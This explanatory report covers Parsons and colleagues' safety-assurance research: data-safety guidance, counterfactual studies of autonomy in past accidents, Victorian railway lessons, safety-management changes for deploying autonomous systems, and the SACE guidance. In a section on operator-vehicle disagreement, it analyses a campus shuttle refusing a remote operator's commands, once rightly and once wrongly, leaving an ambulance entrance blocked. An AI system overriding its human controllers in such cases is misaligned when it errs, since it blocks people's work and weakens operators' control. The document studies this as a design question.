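Parsons and his co-authors presented a paper on service-based safety assurance in 2018 and one on its principles in 2019. The first edition of the club's Service Assurance Guidance dates from 2020, and a paper on accidents came out the same year. Parsons and his co-authors followed these with a step-by-step methodology in 2022 and an analysis of the Mont Blanc tunnel fire in 2023. The titles suggest a progression from principles to guidance to applications. Parsons also led the working group, so some exchange of ideas is likely, but the dates don't establish which text drew on which.

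The title of Parsons's 2026 paper with Hobbs, "Complex Systems Guidance: Learning from Surprises", shows that the paper concerns guidance on complex systems, for which the club has a separate Safer Complex Systems working group. The title doesn't show whether the paper explains existing advice or proposes changes to it.

### Evidence that organisations use the guidance

There is some evidence of practical use, mostly from the DSIWG itself. In 2020 a team used the guidance's prompts in a HAZOP, and its facilitator realised that the team hadn't considered what would happen if too much data overwhelmed the system, or if the system kept rejecting bad data for a long time. The group uses this example to explain its "Goldilocks" property, which requires neither too much data nor too little. The group also describes a faulty transmitter that flooded a safety-critical data link with random noise.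 The receivers checked each message for errors, but there was so much noise that several false messages passed the checks every second.

This suggests that at least one team used the method seriously and that the group learned from it, but the organisation and the system are not named in the account. The group also made small changes to version 3.4 because users asked for greater clarity. It publishes marked-up editions for people who need to check their existing safety arguments.

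Tools are at an earlier stage. Mission Critical Applications, whose staff help write the guidance, has developed a prototype called RADISH to automate parts of the process. In version 4.0, the group was still urging organisations that might benefit from it to get in touch.

Rolls-Royce, Thales, NATS and Highways England have all hosted the group's meetings, which shows interest from large organisations but doesn't show that they adopted the guidance. The group warns that a contributor's employer may not agree with everything in the guidance. Better evidence of adoption would be a contract or regulation that requires the guidance, or a published safety case that claims conformance with it. Volume 1 of version 4.0 provides for claims of conformance but gives no examples.

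## What has Parsons argued about autonomous systems and AI?

Parsons and his co-authors argue that autonomous systems could prevent some accidents, but that a site has to change how it manages safety before it starts using one. Of their three symposium papers on the subject, the 2023 paper with McDermid is the most practical. Parsons has published much less about AI itself.

### Would autonomy have prevented past accidents?

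Parsons and four co-authors re-examined accident reports from air-traffic control, aviation, highways and shipping in *Could the Introduction of Assured Autonomy Change Accident Outcomes?* (Twomey, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022). According to the abstract, they looked at the chain of causes behind each accident, imagined an autonomous function replacing or assisting the human operator, and considered how the outcome might have changed. They also considered what the function would have to do, how engineers could assure it and how it would interact with operators. They thought autonomy could have made a material difference in some areas. The abstract names no accidents and gives no figures.

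The Kathmandu landing shows how much this method depends on which function the analyst imagines. An autonomous function that replaced the crew's judgement about whether to land, used cameras to look for the runway and broke off the approach when it couldn't find one would probably have made the aircraft go around again. One that relied on the navigation database would have brought the aircraft down in the same wrong place. Someone who already knows the cause of the accident will naturally imagine the first function, but designers working beforehand might have built the second. The word "assured" in the paper's title matters because the benefit is only credible if engineers could have justified their confidence in the function before the accident.

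Accident reports are also a biased sample, because they cover times when operators failed and leave out most of the times when an operator noticed something odd and prevented an accident. A system that replaced the operator might not prevent those accidents. It might also cause new ones, but the abstract mentions only potential benefits.

*Automated Driving Systems Understanding Future Collision Patterns*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, has a similar limitation. TRL estimated how many collisions highly automated vehicles might avoid, but said that only new data would show how collision patterns would change and whether "new" types would appear. Counterfactual studies can therefore suggest where autonomy is worth trying, but they can't show that it would make transport safer overall.

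### Lessons from the railways

Parsons, Rivett and Anderson (2023), in *What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us*, looked at steam-age accidents for lessons about self-driving vehicles. The abstract names two accidents. In 1830, Stephenson's *Rocket* killed the politician William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. In 1861, 23 people died when one train ran into another in Clayton Tunnel after confusion over signalling. Parsons and his colleagues mainly argue that people learned from such accidents, which led to better trains, safer working methods and new laws. They expect self-driving vehicles to reduce road deaths, but think "some residual accidents are inevitable" because machine learning may interact unpredictably with human drivers and unforeseen situations.

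The Clayton Tunnel rail accident is old but still relevant. An automatic signal failed to return to danger after a train had entered the tunnel, so the signalman had to step in. He waved a flag at the second train but wasn't sure the driver had seen it, so he telegraphed his colleague at the far end to ask whether the tunnel was clear. The colleague replied that it was, meaning that the first train had come out. The second had stopped inside, and the signalman let a third train in behind it. A remote operator who takes over from a faulty automatic system today could be in much the same position, with little time and incomplete information.

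The analogy is weaker in other respects. Trains can only go where the rails lead, and railways keep most other traffic off the track, whereas cars share the road with cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers. An opinion article in the science magazine Undark (2018) pointed out that rails make automation far easier, and that people still drove most trains more than 50 years after the first attempts to automate them. Updates also differ. A Victorian railway had to alter its locomotives and signals one by one, but a manufacturer can send new software to a whole fleet at once, so a mistake can spread as quickly as a correction.

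Railways were also slow to learn from accidents. The usual way to prevent collisions like the one at Clayton Tunnel is to divide the line into sections and allow only one train into each at a time. Parliament did not require this system on passenger lines until 1889, 28 years after Clayton Tunnel and following another disaster. Some accidents may be inevitable with a new technology, but that does not justify repeating them for so long.

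### Why a safe product is not enough

In *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, McDermid and Parsons (2023) explain how a site's safety management system (SMS) has to change when an autonomous system arrives. An SMS is the set of processes, procedures, management activities and culture that an organisation uses to keep its operations safe. Their examples include a shuttle on a university campus, a pallet system in a factory and a military drone.

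The authors assume the supplier provides a safety case for the product, along with manuals and operating limits. These cover the situations the supplier expects in general, but probably not the corner of the campus where radio signals drop out, the path that floods in winter or the contractors who work beside the route. A separate safety case for the site would help, but the authors think suppliers of generic systems are unlikely to provide one. The system also creates new risks. Staff may get too close to it, or it may hit maintenance equipment.

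McDermid and Parsons propose an "SMS delta", the set of changes that an existing safety management system (SMS) needs. A site's safety staff would produce it using SODA (Safety of Deployed Autonomous Systems), a framework that the University of York was then developing. They would start from information such as the autonomous system's tasks, a map of no-go areas, likely hazards and the site's existing procedures. From this, they would draft fragments of new procedures and combine them using a template.

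A site would typically introduce and eventually retire the system in four stages:

1. commissioning, including trials;
2. remote-controlled operation, possibly with some autonomy;
3. fully autonomous service;
4. withdrawal from service.

Withdrawal of an autonomous system is easy to overlook, but it can be dangerous if the site has come to depend on the system. Before removing a system that detects fires, for example, the site needs a replacement or more human patrols.

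The authors discuss changes in five areas:

| Area | Examples of what the site needs |
|---|---|
| Remote control and autonomous operation | Rules for giving commands and for handling conflicts with the system's own decisions |
| Monitoring and analysis | Regular reports on safety performance, and a plan for lost communications |
| Upgrades and evolution | Procedures for testing software updates and reversing bad ones |
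| Skills, competency and staffing | Training, briefings and support for staff whose work the system takes over |
| Incident and accident management | Recovery equipment, agreements with investigators and procedures for preserving data |

The right plan for lost communications depends on the system. A shuttle could tolerate a short interruption and then stop somewhere safe, but a drone might be safer continuing to a landing site. Staff may also skip safety steps or "play chicken" by standing in front of a vehicle, so Parsons and his co-authors recommend training that covers misuse, with disciplinary action if necessary.

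Some risks develop without any fault. In one of the paper's examples, a farm vehicle always chooses the same route over rough ground, until the ground becomes too muddy to cross. In another, several systems each meet their specifications but are dangerous together. Testing a single vehicle before delivery would probably not reveal either problem.

### When the operator and the vehicle disagree

McDermid and Parsons imagine a remote operator who mistakenly drives a vehicle towards another vehicle or a fixed object. The vehicle may override the operator to avoid a collision, but this makes it harder to decide who is in control and who is responsible for an accident.

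Suppose the vehicle is a campus shuttle that has stopped behind a parked van. A remote operator orders it to pull out and pass, but the operator's video is a second late and a cyclist has just moved into the gap. The shuttle's sensors detect the cyclist, so it doesn't move. The next day, its software mistakes a cloud of steam for a wall, and it stops across an ambulance entrance. The operator orders it forward, and again it doesn't move. A rule that always favoured the operator would have endangered the cyclist, and one that always favoured the shuttle would have left the entrance blocked.

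The paper gives no general rule for such conflicts, but it lists the documents that a site needs. One defines the messages between the shuttle and its controllers, and could ensure that the operator learns why the shuttle has refused a command. Another sets out basic procedures, such as starting a task or requesting assistance. The remote centre needs its own procedures, which might require operators to check the shuttle's surroundings before sending a command. Campus staff also need instructions, especially if they have a hand-held controller, because two people might otherwise send conflicting commands.

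These documents would help, but nobody can consult a checklist in the half-second before a collision. The outcome then depends on the priorities that the manufacturer has built in. McDermid and Parsons accept that procedures may be only part of the answer, and suggest that some "co-design" of the system and the SMS may be valuable. An army ordering a new drone may be able to do this, but a university buying a standard shuttle will have little influence over its design.

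Maintenance staff, by contrast, need to be sure the shuttle won't act on its own. The authors call this isolating autonomy, and they recommend it even for cleaning and recharging. Before replacing a sensor, a technician would disable the autonomous functions and verify they were off. The procedure also has to prevent the remote centre from switching them back on by mistake. Factories have long locked off a machine's power during repairs for the same reason, but a shuttle that takes commands by radio is harder to lock off.

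After an accident, emergency crews may need independent confirmation that a vehicle's autonomy is off, since a damaged vehicle could wrongly report that it is. Even an undamaged shuttle can report its autonomy status only if the manufacturer has included that feature, so writing the site's procedures may reveal a new requirement for the product.

### Updates, training data and logs

McDermid and Parsons point out that software and data largely determine how an autonomous system behaves. They list four types of data: configuration settings, navigation data, site data and training data for machine-learning components. If the university moves a fence and nobody updates the site data, the shuttle could go wrong much as the aircraft at Kathmandu did. New training data are harder to check, because they may change how the shuttle recognises objects in ways that aren't obvious from the data.

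Manufacturers typically send updates wirelessly. The SMS may restrict when an update takes effect, and the site may need a testing ground. It also has to manage a mixed fleet, in which only some vehicles have the new version. Staff may need a briefing after each significant change, because an update could make their predictions of the shuttle's behaviour wrong.

The system also produces large amounts of data, which staff can search for early signs of trouble. After an incident, the site has to preserve the software and data of both the vehicle and the surrounding infrastructure before anything overwrites them. It may have to obscure people's faces in camera footage before sharing it with investigators. The authors note that the vehicle may need the equivalent of an aircraft's black box but leave the details to future work.

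The paper proposes a framework but reports no trial of it. It acknowledges that new procedures may conflict with existing ones, and recommends a full review of the SMS after a site has made the changes. Its tables list 36 items, from maps to agreements with cloud storage providers, which seems like a lot of work for a small site with one slow vehicle, though the paper says the scale of the changes will depend on the system and its setting. A useful trial would have two teams apply the framework separately to the same site, to see whether they found the same hazards and whether staff then followed the procedures.

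### York's guidance and the club's guidance

York planned SODA as part of a family of guidance documents that also includes AMLAS, which covers machine-learning components, and SACE, which covers a complete autonomous system in a complex environment. Parsons co-wrote SACE, and York issued the first version in July 2022 as *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022).

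SACE has eight stages that help developers build a safety case. Developers first define where and how the system will operate, and identify situations in which its decisions could be dangerous. They then specify how it must behave to keep those risks acceptable, turn this into safety requirements, justify the design and deal with possible failures. Another stage concerns operation outside the intended conditions, and the last is verification. The shuttle's developer might have to show that the shuttle was safe on an ordinary day, and that it would detect when heavy snow was beyond its limits and respond safely.

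Version 1.1, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (July 2026), mainly revised the stage on verification. It still covers only work done before deployment. It refers readers to other guidance on machine-learning components and ethics, but not on operational safety management, which SODA was supposed to address. McDermid and Parsons listed SODA as "in preparation" in 2023, and York doesn't seem to have published it since.

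SACE also assumes that somebody has already decided what counts as "sufficiently safe". It recognises that this decision is difficult, partly because people must weigh the new risks of autonomy against its benefits. The counterfactual method in the 2022 accident paper covers only one side of that comparison.

The SCSC's guidance on autonomy, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, comes from a different working group from the one Parsons chairs. He isn't a named author of the first edition (Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019) or the second (Alexander, Asgari and colleagues, 2020). The third edition (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) lists him as a contributor, along with Rivett and Twomey. It gives his employer as CGI, so he probably contributed before he moved to York.

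It is impossible to tell how much Parsons wrote. Under the terms of reference (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2018), the group doesn't identify individual contributions, and a person could count as a participant by attending one meeting. The fourth edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2024), credits the group as a whole.

The group's guidance sets objectives for individual computations, such as recognising an object in an image, for the architecture around them, and for the complete vehicle or other platform. It deliberately leaves matters such as staff competence to an organisation's SMS, so McDermid and Parsons's paper covers part of what the guidance omits. The guidance has a similar weakness to the paper's. In 2022 the group said several projects had applied its objectives, but that the objectives still had a much stronger basis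 in theory than in practice.

### Parsons on AI

Parsons makes his most specific point about AI in a footnote to his paper with McDermid. In UK civil aviation, a system doesn't count as autonomous if a remote operator can intervene, and some industries have managed such systems for many years. Parsons and McDermid think the real difficulty arises when nobody could realistically intervene, or when AI supports decisions that are unpredictable or hard to explain. A safety management system then has to take account of how those decisions affect staff, they argue.

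The summary of *Safe AI Systems* (Parsons, 2024), which the club's index credits to Parsons, describes the rapid evolution of AI as a shock to the world and predicts further sudden advances. According to the summary, safety engineers therefore have to assure systems that contain AI, such as self-driving vehicles, drones and software that interprets medical images. They may also use AI in their own work, to produce designs or even write safety cases.

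A language model might help with a safety case by spotting a gap in a long argument that human reviewers had missed. But writing a safety case forces engineers to examine their own reasoning, so they may understand the system less well if a model writes it. If a model wrote the case for the hospital's prescribing system, somebody would still have to check that the update log existed and supported the claim.

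The Safety Critical Systems Club announced a session called "Can we make safe AI" for the 2024 symposium, with a panel of experts, and it set up a Safe AI working group the same year. The club says AI was one of the two main themes in 2025. Parsons presumably helped to choose these subjects, but they show little about his own views. There seems to be no published account of anything he said about AI at the 2026 symposium.
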